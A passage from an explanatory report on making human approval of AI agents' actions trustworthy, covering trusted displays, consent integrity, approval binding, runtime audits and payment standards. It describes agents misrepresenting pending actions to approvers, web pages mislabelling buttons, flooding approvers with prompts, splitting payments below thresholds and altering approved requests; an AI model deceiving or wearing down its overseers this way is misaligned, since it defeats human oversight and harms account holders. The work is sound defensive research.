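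Two other flaws disclosed that day had a similar effect. In one, the computer could change the details after the device had displayed them but before it signed, by sending a new command while the person was still reading (Ledger, 2026). In the other, a person who had accepted a payment during a currency swap could grant permission to spend their tokens without seeing that request (Ledger, 2026). Lyon (2026), in *OneKey 'hacked' already-patched Ledger app*, reports that a rival manufacturer reproduced an exchange of transactions on an outdated version of the app. Ledger replied that no user had been hacked, and a corrected version was already available. The flaws still matter when comparing devices, because a protected screen can't be trusted if the app that writes to it can't be.

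### Lost devices and weaker fallbacks

A key that cannot leave its device is lost with the device, so Countersign has no backup. Someone who loses their phone enrols a new one with a new key, and the service needs to identify them as reliably as it did the first time. If a call to the support desk is enough to enrol a new phone, an attacker will make that call instead of attacking the existing phone.

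A bank can replace a customer's key, but nobody can reissue the key to a cryptocurrency address, so hardware wallets let owners write down a recovery phrase. One device can hold both a recoverable key for the coins and a non-exportable key for approving an agent's actions, as a Ledger does.

Fallbacks added for convenience create the same kind of gap. Breckenridge and colleagues found that push-approval apps often fall back on text messages, passcodes whose secret can be exported, or enrolment from a backup. These fallbacks make sense for logins, where they keep the rightful owner from being locked out, but for approvals they let an attacker choose the weakest method the service still accepts. Buying customers a token with a screen achieves little if the bank's website has an "I don't have my token" link that sends an email instead.

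### Relying on the manufacturer

An attestation moves trust from the customer's laptop to a manufacturer. The service relies on the manufacturer to guard its root key and to build devices that behave as described in their certificates. On phones, it also needs Google's or Apple's servers to be reachable to issue attestations.

ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026) reports that attackers emptied 1,196 Bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes, taking about $70 million. Analysts linked the theft to Coldcard, a hardware wallet. Because of a programming error from March 2021, the wallet had been creating keys with a predictable software routine instead of the chip's random number generator. An attacker who can work out the key does not need the device, its screen or its owner. In Kodathala and colleagues' terms, the key had become a forgeable factor, and even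 careful owners had no way to notice.

In the other case, the device was genuine. *Tampered Ledger* (Fernandez, 2026) describes an implant that Ledger confirmed in at least one wallet sold by an authorised reseller in Asia. Somebody had added a small processor that read the 24-word recovery phrase as it appeared on the screen during setup, and a mobile modem that transmitted it. The secure chip was authentic and its software unaltered, so attestation would have succeeded. Attestation checks the chip that holds the key but not the wires between that chip and the screen, and a "private" display depends on those wires.

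This implant would not have helped an agent get a false approval through Countersign, whose key never appears on the screen. An implant that could alter the display or press the buttons might have helped. Both attacks need physical access to the device before it reaches its owner, so they are much harder to carry out on a large scale than an attack by malicious email.

### When the agent operates the phone

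A phone is a good second device for an agent that runs on a laptop, but not for one that operates the phone itself, because the phone is then the machine that needs supervision. Agents that operate phones often do so through the same Android accessibility services that banking malware abuses.

Approval by a tap on the screen fails because the agent can tap. A secret code on the phone's display also fails because the agent can read it. Countersign is designed to remain secure even if other software can read its screen and tap on it. It accepts only a fingerprint or face, which the sensor passes directly to secure hardware. The agent can still make a request appear, but it cannot answer the request.

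That holds only while the phone's operating system keeps the agent out of Countersign's window. An agent that escapes its limits on a laptop doesn't affect the phone, but one that escapes them on the phone can change what the person sees before they give their fingerprint. For large payments, a wallet or token that the agent cannot run on is safer, though it is another device that the person has to buy and carry, and could lose.

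Blocking all accessibility services would also exclude people who depend on them. Android warns developers that its protected prompts may be unavailable while such services are running, so a blind customer who relies on a screen reader may be unable to use them. If a bank offers that customer a weaker method instead, anyone who can pretend to need that method can bypass the protected prompt.

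## Making the prompt describe the real action

The signers at Bybit relied on a description that the thieves' script had written. A trusted path would not have corrected that description, because such a path only delivers a prompt unaltered. A bank's app has the same weakness if it displays an AI agent's own note about a payment.

To prevent this, the controlling system itself has to turn the pending action into the text or picture the person sees, a step called *rendering*. This is easy for a bank transfer, but for a command or a click on a web page, the system must first work out what the action will do.

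### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures raised this problem long before AI agents did. A person who signs a paper contract signs the sheet they have read, but a digital signature covers a file, and the signer reads only what their software displays. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, two of the company's executives, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998 for the requirement that the displayed content match the signed file.

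In *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) made Word, Excel and PDF documents and formatted emails whose visible content changed even though the signature still passed the check. Some displayed different text after a certain date. Others took part of their content from a remote file, which the author could still edit after someone had signed.

Kain and colleagues' university was planning to use digital signatures for expense forms and homework. An employee could have submitted a form that displayed modest sums to the manager who signed it and larger sums to the office that paid. A student could have handed in an assignment before the deadline and finished it afterwards. Kain and colleagues write that their findings stopped the university from introducing the system.

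The cryptography worked correctly in these attacks, but the displayed text depended on things outside the signed file, such as the date or the reader's software. Some signing products resisted most of the attacks, while others accepted nearly all of them. The researchers considered file formats that cannot contain changing content, but hesitated to certify any existing format as safe and doubted that users would accept such limits.

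Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) accepted in *Robust WYSIWYS* that their method applies directly only to plain text in ASCII, a basic set of letters, digits and punctuation. Anything with a more elaborate layout would need a specially defined language. They also considered signing on a general-purpose computer untrustworthy in principle, because it is hard to establish that the computer is working as intended.

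Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that nobody ever sees the bits they sign, only one representation of them. They propose a more exact requirement:

What the signer sees ≡ what any later reader sees

Here ≡ means "has the same meaning as", and the requirement applies at any later time and on any computer. The two versions can look different. For example, a blurred fax of an order is still the same order.

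The person approving a prompt reads a description, and the controlling system then carries out an action, so the description has to match the action's effects. Checking that they match requires some way of working out the effects in advance.

### Four conditions for AI agents

Weng applies the idea to AI agents under the name *consent integrity*. Agents are harder to deal with than signed payments because the attacker controls the program that normally writes the description, and because the action may be a computer command whose effects are hard to tell from its text.

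Weng's definition has four conditions, which must hold for every consequential action:

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator, which intercepts the agent's actions, computes the description from the action itself and never from the agent's account of it.
2. Coverage of the relevant facts: the description includes everything that matters for security, even if the command disguises it. Weng lists sending data over the network, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, destroying data irreversibly, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the project folder.
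3. A trusted path: the agent cannot draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it.
4. Binding: no other action can run under the approval.

A prompt can meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, the mediator itself may write "Run the project's setup script", and that description may be true. But if the script sends the user's passwords to a stranger, the prompt omits the important fact.

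### The gap between a command and its meaning

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose an agent tries to run "python3 pay_bills.py". The mediator has the exact command, but the command contains no payee or amount. The mediator can read the file, but the file may call other programs, download further instructions or create new ones as it runs. A compiled program is even harder to read because it consists of machine instructions. Computer scientists have also proved that no program can predict what every other program will do.

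Intercepting the action later doesn't necessarily help. By the time the payment reaches the operating system's network functions, it may be an encrypted message to the bank's address. The mediator can confirm that the message is leaving the computer but cannot read the payee.

An earlier request, such as "pay Alice 500 euros" in the named fields of a payment tool, is easy to describe, but the description will be wrong if the tool does something else with those fields. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues designed deals with this by carrying out the request itself.

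Because no analyser can interpret every command, Weng sets a weaker goal. The analyser must display every relevant fact it can reliably extract and label any command it cannot classify as *uninspectable* or high-risk. The other three conditions stay the same. This is meant to prevent *silent approval bypasses*, in which a security-relevant action runs after approval although the mediator neither displayed the relevant fact nor gave a warning. A user who approves an uninspectable command at least knows that the analyser could not determine what it does.

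### What the prototype missed

Weng built the analyser in about 500 lines of Python. It removes padding, decodes disguised text and reads any script the command would run. It records which files came from the network, so it can detect when an agent downloads a program in one step and runs it in another. Commands it classifies as harmless run without a prompt.

Two public catalogues provided the main tests. GTFOBins lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages gives examples of normal use. The table shows what the prototype did with each.

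| Result | Catalogued abuse | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Commands tested | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt with the label "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

A list of trusted tools largely determines both the 10.0% and the 87.0%. The analyser labels a command uninspectable if its tool is not on the list, and it labelled 83.4% of the ordinary commands uninspectable for this reason. All 133 abuse commands that passed silently used a tool on the list. With a shorter list, the analyser would let fewer abuse commands through but label more ordinary commands uninspectable.

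Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands in this way can choose where it falls on the trade-off but cannot avoid it. Better rules still reduce silent passes, which fell from 15.0% to 10.0% after Weng extended the analyser to detect writes outside the project folder and more ways of reading passwords.

The 133 silent passes varied in seriousness. In 85 of them, the command wrote to a temporary folder, which the analyser allowed. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that could do harm only if a later command used them, and 8 did something basic, such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 were the clearest failures and included text editors and viewers that can start other programs.

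The table also shows that the label "uninspectable" appeared more often on ordinary commands than on abuses, so it gives the user little help in telling them apart. Warnings about a specific danger were over three times as common among the abuses, so they are more informative. If most prompts have the vaguer label, there is a serious risk of *approval fatigue*, the tendency to approve without reading after many requests.

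The 87.0% figure probably overstates how many uninspectable commands a coding agent would produce. The catalogue covers 6,503 tools and counts each example once, while an agent is likely to use a few common tools repeatedly. A trusted list suited to one project could therefore work better than the catalogue figures suggest, though an attacker could still misuse the tools on it.

Weng also tested 22 deceptive commands written for the study. The prototype explained 17, labelled the other five and passed none silently. A simulated approver that relied on the agent's own account approved all 22. Weng acknowledges that the catalogue results are better evidence, because the same person wrote both these commands and the analyser.

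The prototype included the analyser, the rendering and the binding, but no trusted path. Weng assumed that one existed and that the agent could not bypass the mediator. A simple program that gave false descriptions of its commands stood in for a real agent. The percentages therefore measure how well the analyser recognises commands, and a working product would still have to protect the prompt from the agent.

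### Prompts built from structured requests

The gap is smaller when an agent uses tools with named fields, because the tool's developer has already stated what each value means. Kodathala and colleagues render the approval prompt, which they call a card, from those fields. Their main rules are:

- List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title.
- Make invisible characters visible, and shorten long values with a clear warning.
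- Keep names that the agent chose away from the card's own labels.
- Show what type of value each field contains, so that two different actions never produce the same card.
- Put the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted.

The fourth rule addresses a problem the researchers found when testing the form feature of the MCP tool standard. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both went through after the simulated user accepted. The MCP specification already directs sensitive requests to a different feature.

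The researchers then tested cards on simulated tasks from AgentDojo in which the agent lied about what it was doing. 54% of attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the card, compared with 3% when the gateway rendered it from the actual request. That 3% all used actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking for approval.

These figures come from a simulated approver that compares the card perfectly with the user's task, which no person would do. Another simulated approver treated the agent's explanation as true whenever it was visible. With that approver, the gateway's card gave no improvement, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. Adding a true description may therefore not be enough if the false one stays on the screen.

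An incomplete description also lets more attacks through. When the simulated approver sometimes overlooked differences, 20% of attacks got past a card showing only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. The smaller card left out an email's text and any extra recipients.

Kodathala and colleagues also used 15 language models as approvers, a role models already have in some coding agents. The models refused 30% of attacks when they read only the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's card. Unlike the trusting simulated approver, they did about as well when the card came with the agent's explanation as when they read the card alone.

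When judging from the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when judging from the agent's text. Most of these refusals occurred because the test messages contained placeholders such as "<report placeholder>", which the models reasonably considered suspicious. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the test didn't measure how often a person would notice the same differences.

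### The Verifiable Action Card

In an *agentic browser*, which clicks and types on web pages for its user, the pending action is often a click on a button. The owner of the page chooses the button's label, and nothing guarantees that the label matches what the button does. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser that ignores the label when it asks for approval. It has five components:

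1. *Provenance fencing* marks which text came from the user and which came from the web page before the language model reads it.
2. An *action descriptor* records what the click will do. Immediately before the click, the browser reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the button and the form it belongs to.
3. The *card* displays these details in the browser's own part of the window, where the page cannot draw. Deny is the default answer.
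4. A *risk gate* decides which actions need a card. It adds a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to send or change something.
5. *Execution binding* compares the outgoing request with the approved recipient and amount, and stops it if they differ.

In one test, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft" that actually sends 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary confirmation repeats the label, so the user has no reason to refuse. The card instead shows the transfer, the stranger's address and the amount, with a warning that these details came from the page.

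Irshad and colleagues tested the browser on 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks. They used five models: gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B. The table combines the results of 293 trials.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
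| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% |

The card caused almost no drop in completed tasks, and the browser never wrongly blocked a legitimate task. Users would have had to answer about one prompt per legitimate task. Removing the provenance marks did not change the attack success rate, which suggests that the protection came mainly from reading the real action. A separate, smaller run with GPT-4.1 gave similar results, with attack success falling from 80% to 0%.

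The paper gives two ranges for how often attacks succeed when no confirmation is required. The range is 68% to 100% in the abstract and the results by model, but 80% to 100% in the list of contributions. The first is correct, because the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 68%. The 100% comes from Qwen3.6-27B, which had only seven usable trials.

The 0% is also somewhat uncertain. If the trials were spread evenly, the full card faced about 40 attacks, and no successes in 40 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The models are older than those in current agents, and newer ones may well refuse more of these attacks on their own. The models' age matters less for the card's result than for the baseline, because the browser checks the action after the model has chosen it.

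No human users took part in this study either. A simulated user refused every card with a warning. When the confirmation repeated the button's label, the simulated user refused only if it contained one of five alarming words, such as "transfer", that the task had not mentioned. The paper describes this as the same user with different evidence, but the two decision rules also differ. The result is good evidence that the browser can detect these attacks, but we can infer little from it about how many people would heed the warning.

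The test pages were simple forms on the researchers' own server. Many real websites build requests in code, and the recipient may not appear in any form the browser can read. Even a correctly read value can be ambiguous. In one attack, a page offering to take a 20 dollar payment submitted the amount 2000. Some payment systems count in cents, and in those 2000 would have been correct. If a card displays "2000" without a unit, the user can't tell whether it means 20 dollars or 2,000 dollars.

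### Who is responsible for checking

Some developers argue that the user must check what an agent proposes. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for reviewing code and commands before approving them. In 2026, there was a dispute over how far this responsibility extends.

The security company Wiz examined six coding assistants. Its *GhostApproval* reports that in several of them, the prompt named a harmless-looking project file when the edit would change a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. With Claude Code, the real target appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the prompt.

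Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. According to Weng, developers had given a similar answer to an earlier report of forged descriptions. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not announced a fix when Wiz published its findings in July.

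Anthropic later told Wiz that it added a warning about such files in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, for Claude Code and does not explain the difference. Both agree that current versions warn the user.

Anthropic's argument has some force. A folder of malicious code is dangerous in many ways, including that a user who trusts it may run its programs without looking at them, and no prompt can protect against every careless decision. But trusting a folder is different from agreeing to change a file outside it, and Wiz argues that informed consent requires accurate information. Even a user who read the whole prompt would not have learned which file the agent was about to change. To find out, they would have had to look up each file's real location before each approval, which the software could do instantly.

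Wiz therefore has the better case when the software can find the relevant fact. When it cannot, as with an unfamiliar compiled program, the developers' position is more reasonable, provided the prompt makes clear that the fact is missing. Even then, users can take responsibility for only a limited number of such decisions. A tool that labelled 87% of its commands uninspectable would leave users to do most of the analysis themselves.

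## Tying one approval to one action

An accurate prompt protects the customer only if the bank then makes the payment the prompt described. Three properties tie an approval to an action. *Binding* makes the approval valid for only one exact action. *Freshness* means the approval belongs to the current request and expires if unused. *Single use* means the approval can trigger the action at most once.

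An approval can be tied to one action, usable only once, or short-lived, and it can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a signature without a nonce is tied to one payment but can be reused to repeat that payment, while a six-digit login code expires soon but works for any payment.

### The European rule for payments

Banks in the European Union have a legal duty to bind approvals. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this *dynamic linking*. When a customer makes a payment online, the regulation's Article 5 sets four requirements:

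1. The customer learns the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The code the bank accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the customer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the displayed details from alteration at every stage, so a correct code does not satisfy the rule if the description shown with it is false. Article 4 adds that the bank may accept each code only once.

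The rule is looser for batches. If a customer approves several payments together, the code must be specific to the total and the list of payees. Read literally, this would let a program swap the sums in a batch that pays 500 euros to Alice and 300 to Bob, because the total and the names stay the same. A bank can prevent this by computing the code from each payment in the batch.

The Commission amended the regulation in 2022 and 2023 but left Article 5 unchanged. A larger change is pending. The European Parliament's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026) concerns an early agreement on a new payments regulation and a directive that would repeal the law underlying the current rules. Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. At the start of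 November, Parliament still had to vote, and neither text was law.

### From the payment to a signature

An AI agent's actions can involve much more than an amount and a payee, so Kodathala and colleagues bind each approval to every detail of the request. Their reference design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), places a gateway between the agent and the systems it acts on. The gateway is the controlling system, and it handles the payment to Alice as follows.

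1. The agent asks to pay Alice 500 euros. The gateway writes the request as a record with named fields for the tool, the account, the amount, the currency, the customer, the session and the expiry time.
2. It puts the record into one standard form and computes the digest *h*.
3. It stores the record and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending approval.
4. The customer's phone displays a prompt that the gateway has written from the stored record. If the customer agrees, the phone's passkey signs a challenge that contains *h*, the identifier and a nonce.
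5. The gateway checks the signature with the customer's public key and keeps it as a receipt.
6. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored payment.

Write C for the function that puts data into standard form, and H for the digest function. Then

*h* = H(C(payment))

challenge = H(C(label, *h*, identifier, nonce, *g*))

The label identifies the signature's purpose, so nobody can pass the signature off as one made for another purpose. The last value, *g*, is the digest of a standing permission if the customer grants one, and is otherwise empty.

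The standard form gives each payment a single digest, even if programs list its fields in a different order. ASU uses a published format called JCS, which fixes the order of the fields and the way numbers are written. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a standard for online shopping, requires the same format for approvals because several systems may pass them along and check them months later. Kodathala and colleagues examined a Microsoft design that formats decimal numbers differently and found that three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. Such a mismatch blocks a legitimate action but does not let a false one through.

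The challenge needs named fields for a similar reason. If the gateway just joined the values, identifier 1 with nonce 23 would produce the same characters as identifier 12 with nonce 3, and one signature could be valid for both.

To reduce ambiguity in the request itself, ASU rejects fields that a tool's developer has not declared. It allows only one amount per request, so an agent cannot make a spending check ambiguous by supplying several. It also replaces shortcuts in file paths with the real location before computing the digest.

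### If the payee changes

Suppose malware tries to redirect the 500 euros to a stranger. If it changes the payee before the gateway stores the record, the customer's phone displays the stranger's name. If it submits a different payment while the prompt is open, the gateway creates a second record with its own digest *h′*, and the customer's signature covers only *h*.

After the customer approves, the malware can send the identifier with the stranger's account number. The gateway computes the digest of what it received, finds that it differs from *h*, and runs nothing. If the malware sends only the identifier, the gateway takes the details from its own record and pays Alice.

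Sending the identifier twice does not pay Alice a second time either. The gateway changes the status from "approved" to "used" in a single step, which only one of two simultaneous requests can complete.

When another system has to carry out the action, ASU can issue a short-lived token signed by the gateway. The token contains *h*, the name of the system, an expiry time and a number that the system accepts only once. The receiving system has to check the signature and each of these values, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

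### If the circumstances change

An approved request can have a different effect if circumstances change before it is carried out. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes an agent that publishes a make-up quiz for one student. The teacher approves the quiz, the student and the opening hours, on the condition that the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. The program checks these conditions again just before publishing, and if either no longer holds, it stops and prepares a new request.

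In the slides' sample code, an approval lasts 15 minutes. A short expiry leaves less time for circumstances to change, but it cannot replace the second check because a file or a list of recipients can change within seconds. For the payment to Alice, the danger is greatest if the record identifies her by something that can later be linked to a different bank account, such as a phone number. Storing the account number itself removes that risk.

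### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues divide their test for an independent factor into seven properties.

| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent cannot read, forge, answer, cover or replay the approval | The agent approves its own payment |
| Effect binding | Only the action whose digest the person's device signed can run | The approval for Alice pays a stranger |
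| Freshness and single use | Each approval expires and runs at most one action | Alice receives 500 euros twice |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code writes the prompt from the action, and different actions look different | The prompt names Alice, but the payment is to a stranger |
| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the public key can check what the device signed | The customer denies approving, and the bank has no proof |
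| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the person agreed to leave open | Permission to pay Alice pays somebody else |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot succeed by sending many requests | The customer approves the twentieth prompt to be rid of it |

Microsoft's design and a 2026 proposal called SUDP had already tied a fresh approval to a digest of the action, and the researchers do not claim to have invented this mechanism. The study contributes a set of attacks on such designs and measurements of how well each design resists them.

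### The proof and its three assumptions

The researchers modelled ASU in Tamarin, the proof program Basin and colleagues also used. In the model, the agent chooses every request and every word of its explanation, and it sees every signature. Tamarin checked 53 statements about ASU and several weakened versions of it, for an unlimited number of approvals. Some statements were true and others false, all as the researchers had predicted.

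The central result is that if a payment runs, the person approved that payment beforehand. It depends on three assumptions:

1. The person decides from the trusted part of the prompt and ignores the agent's explanation.
2. Only the owner of the phone can register the first key for an account.
3. The web page that asks the phone for a signature shows the action that the phone is about to sign.

The researchers removed the assumptions one at a time, and Tamarin found an attack each time. Without the first, an agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the person believes it. Without the second, the agent can register its own key for someone who has none and approve its own requests. ASU prevents this by requiring a one-time link that reaches the owner by another route. Without the third, a malicious page can display one payment and have the phone sign another.

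Several guarantees don't need all three assumptions. Single use needs none of them, because it depends only on the gateway's records. Proving that the phone signed a particular digest requires only the second. In a dispute, the receipt is therefore strong evidence of what the key signed but weaker evidence of what the customer saw. A device that displays the action on its own screen, such as the Talisman token, would make the third assumption easier to accept.

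The weakened versions show which component provides which guarantee. When an approval identifies only the session, it can still be used only once, but it is no longer bound to one action. When the agent writes the prompt, the phone still signs the right digest, but the person has agreed to something else. When the phone and the gateway share one secret key, every guarantee holds except non-repudiation, because the gateway could have produced the proof itself.

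The model does not estimate how often the first assumption is true. It also leaves out any free text that a standing permission lets the agent change.

### What agent software does by default

Developers usually build agents on a *runtime*, a library that calls the language model, runs its tools and can pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They tested nine, using a stand-in for the language model so that the model's behaviour could not affect the results, and examined the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no approval mechanism. Two others have two mechanisms each, so the results have twelve rows.

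To test binding, the researchers checked whether an attacker could change the action between its approval and its execution. They counted a program as an attacker if it could use the runtime's documented command for resuming a paused task or write to where the runtime stores paused tasks. They did not count an approver who edits the request. They could measure binding in eight rows.

| Approval mechanism | Bound? | What happened |
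|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Rejects a resumed task whose details differ |
| AutoGen, approval for running code | Yes | Runs exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK | Yes | Keeps the details on the server |
| Google ADK | Partly | Resists false confirmations, but not changes to the stored session |
| LangGraph | No | Runs whatever details the saved task contains on resuming |
| Agno | No | Accepts changed details through its interface for continuing a task |
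| Pydantic AI | No | Runs the details in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, check before each tool call | No | Lets a later piece of code alter an approved request |

The researchers rate the CrewAI gap as minor. An earlier report had already made the Agno problem public and listed 3.0.9 as the last affected version, but the same test still succeeded on 3.1.3, the newest release they tested.

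Single-use approvals could also be reused. In five rows, the runtime recorded that it had used an approval, but it kept that record in the saved task. Restoring an earlier copy of the task made the approval valid again, and the action ran a second time. A nonce that the controlling system stores separately would prevent this.

The researchers could test flooding in seven rows and found no limit on the number of requests in any of them. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. The researchers concluded from the code that no runtime creates a signed record that an outsider could check. Most store the approval as a yes or no.

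A product built on a runtime marked "No" in the table is open to attack only if the attacker can reach the resume command or the stored task. A careful developer can keep both out of the agent's reach. But both are often in the agent's own process, and a developer who adds the standard pause may reasonably assume that the library keeps them out of reach. The results exclude Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, for which the researchers wrote test procedures but did not run them.

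### What binding achieved in the experiments

Kodathala and colleagues ran nine approval methods, including no approval, through the same gateway to find out what each safeguard contributes. A scripted agent tried a range of attacks in 27,108 trials, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if a simulated ledger recorded the harmful action. A second experiment used 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo. The researchers simulated the human approvers in both experiments, using assumed error rates.

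Four attacks took place after the approval. The agent changed the request, reused an old approval, extended a standing permission to a new recipient, or redirected a file path. All four succeeded in every trial when the approval named only the session, and none ever succeeded against ASU. A one-time code never stopped a changed request or a redirected path, as expected, since the code isn't tied to the action.

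These results hardly depend on the simulated people, because the attack begins after the approval. They come close to demonstrating that the software works as designed, and they are the most reliable results in the study.

### What the trusted prompt achieved

Binding an approval to an action does not protect a person who approves the wrong action. In the AgentDojo tests with forged descriptions, 54% of attacks succeeded with the agent's card. The approval was bound to the real request, but that request was the attacker's action, and the phone correctly signed it.

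The 54% is an average across different kinds of tasks. With the agent's card, attacks succeeded in 30% of cases in the travel tasks, 67% in the banking tasks and 80% in the tasks for Slack, a messaging service. The 3% that succeeded with the gateway's card all came from web requests in the Slack tasks.

The researchers automatically selected the newest AI models from nine companies, 15 in all, to act as approvers. The trusted card raised their overall catch rate from 30% to 98% and helped every model. The weakest model caught 13% of attacks from the agent's description and 90% from the card.

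Detection depended heavily on the type of attack. From the description alone, the models never caught an extra recipient or hidden text, because the agent had mentioned neither. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses, because the description repeated the suspicious address. The card was least effective when the agent replaced a detail with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped, but the models still caught 88% of these attacks.

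With the trusted card, the models refused 16% of harmless requests overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 39%. Most of those refusals were due to placeholder text, which may also have helped the models refuse attacks. If every attack refusal that mentioned placeholder text were counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of attacks.

### Why the second device made no difference

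One of the nine methods displayed the trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. It did as well as ASU in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of the 140 comparisons on the scripted attacks. The other three comparisons involved standing permissions, which only ASU offered.

The design of the tests guaranteed this result, as the researchers acknowledge. None of their attacks compromised the computer's display, so the card on the computer was as accurate as the one on the phone. A phone is meant to protect against an attacker who controls the whole computer. The channel theorem covers that case, but these experiments did not test it. The phone's key also provides the signature that a third party can check. A company that trusts its computers and doesn't need that evidence may gain little from the second device.

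### Attacks that approval did not stop

Flooding remained a problem because a simulated person who sometimes overlooked differences always gave in eventually if the agent could send unlimited requests. ASU allows one open prompt per session and locks out an agent after three refusals. These limits reduced the agent's success rate to between 45% and 60%, but it could still succeed because each remaining prompt gave the person another chance to make a mistake.

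In a separate simulation, approvers became more careless with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway sent no prompts, 35% when it prompted for every action, and 31% when it prompted only for amounts and new payees. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the figures do not show which is best. Under the third policy, most successful attacks used actions that it allowed without a prompt.

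An agent can also split a large payment into smaller ones that each stay below the amount that requires approval. This always worked until the gateway began counting a user's actions together. ASU's default settings require a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

### Four designs for approving an agent's actions

The designs that companies and standards bodies have published bind different things, and they leave different parts of the work to others.

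| Design | What the approval covers | Who describes the action | Signature from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | One purchase, or a set of limits | A trusted program | Usually |
| Microsoft's action-bound approval | The whole action | The application that uses it | No |
| MCP elicitation | A reply to a tool's question | The tool's server | No |
| CIBA with detailed requests | The details in the request | The service that makes the request | No |

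Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop first signs the contents of the basket. The agent then prepares two *mandates*, one authorising the purchase and the other the payment. Both contain the digest of the signed basket, so an approved payment cannot pay for different goods. A program called the trusted surface displays the purchase and obtains the user's signature. This program must not use a language model, and every check must run in ordinary, predictable code.

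AP2 rejected every attack on binding that Kodathala and colleagues tried. Its sample display was weaker because it shows a name that the shop chooses, while the mandate identifies the payee by a separate code. Two payees can therefore look the same to the user.

Microsoft publishes its approval design as part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of tools that check an agent's actions while it runs. Each approval covers a digest of the complete action, works once, and fails if anything is missing or different. An answer from a language model cannot count as a human approval. Kodathala and colleagues call it the strongest outside design they tested. But it leaves the application to decide how requests are displayed and where they are approved. Their test program also opened 50 requests without reaching a limit.

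In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), *elicitation* lets a tool ask the user a question in the middle of a task. According to MCP's *Elicitation* (2026), the tool's server writes the message, and the user can accept, decline or dismiss it. The agent's application must show which server is asking. Passwords and payment details must go through a separate web page. If the user accepts such a request, they have agreed only to open the page.

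The study's audit counted MCP's Python software as bound because the server kept the details of the action. But its attack tests found that the user's "accept" was not tied to any action, so the server could describe one payment and make another. Both results are correct, since other parties could not change the action but the user had to rely on the server to describe it accurately.

Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, the server no longer has to store a request while it waits for the user's answer. Instead, it gives the application a sealed note about the request, and the application sends the note back with the answer and the original details. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat the returned note as if an attacker had written it. If the note affects permissions, the server must be able to detect changes to it. The specification recommends,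 but does not require, that the note include the user's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the important details. Even with all three, someone could send the same note twice before it expires, so a server that makes payments has to keep its own list of used notes.

CIBA, the standard for sending approval requests to a phone, can carry more than a short binding message. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds named fields, such as a payee and an amount, which the phone can display. Kodathala and colleagues note that the service making the request supplies these details, and that approval produces an access token, not a signature by the user. The system that receives the token therefore has to compare each action with the approved details. Anyone who obtains the token can use it within those limits.

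None of the last three designs gives an outsider proof of what the person approved. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft that is not an adopted standard, proposes a receipt that would. The person's device would check their identity and then sign the exact action, and others could verify the receipt without relying on the company that ran the agent.

### The risk in "allow similar actions"

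Many approval prompts let users allow similar actions in the future without being asked again. This standing permission is deliberately not tied to one action, so its safety depends on who decides which actions count as similar.

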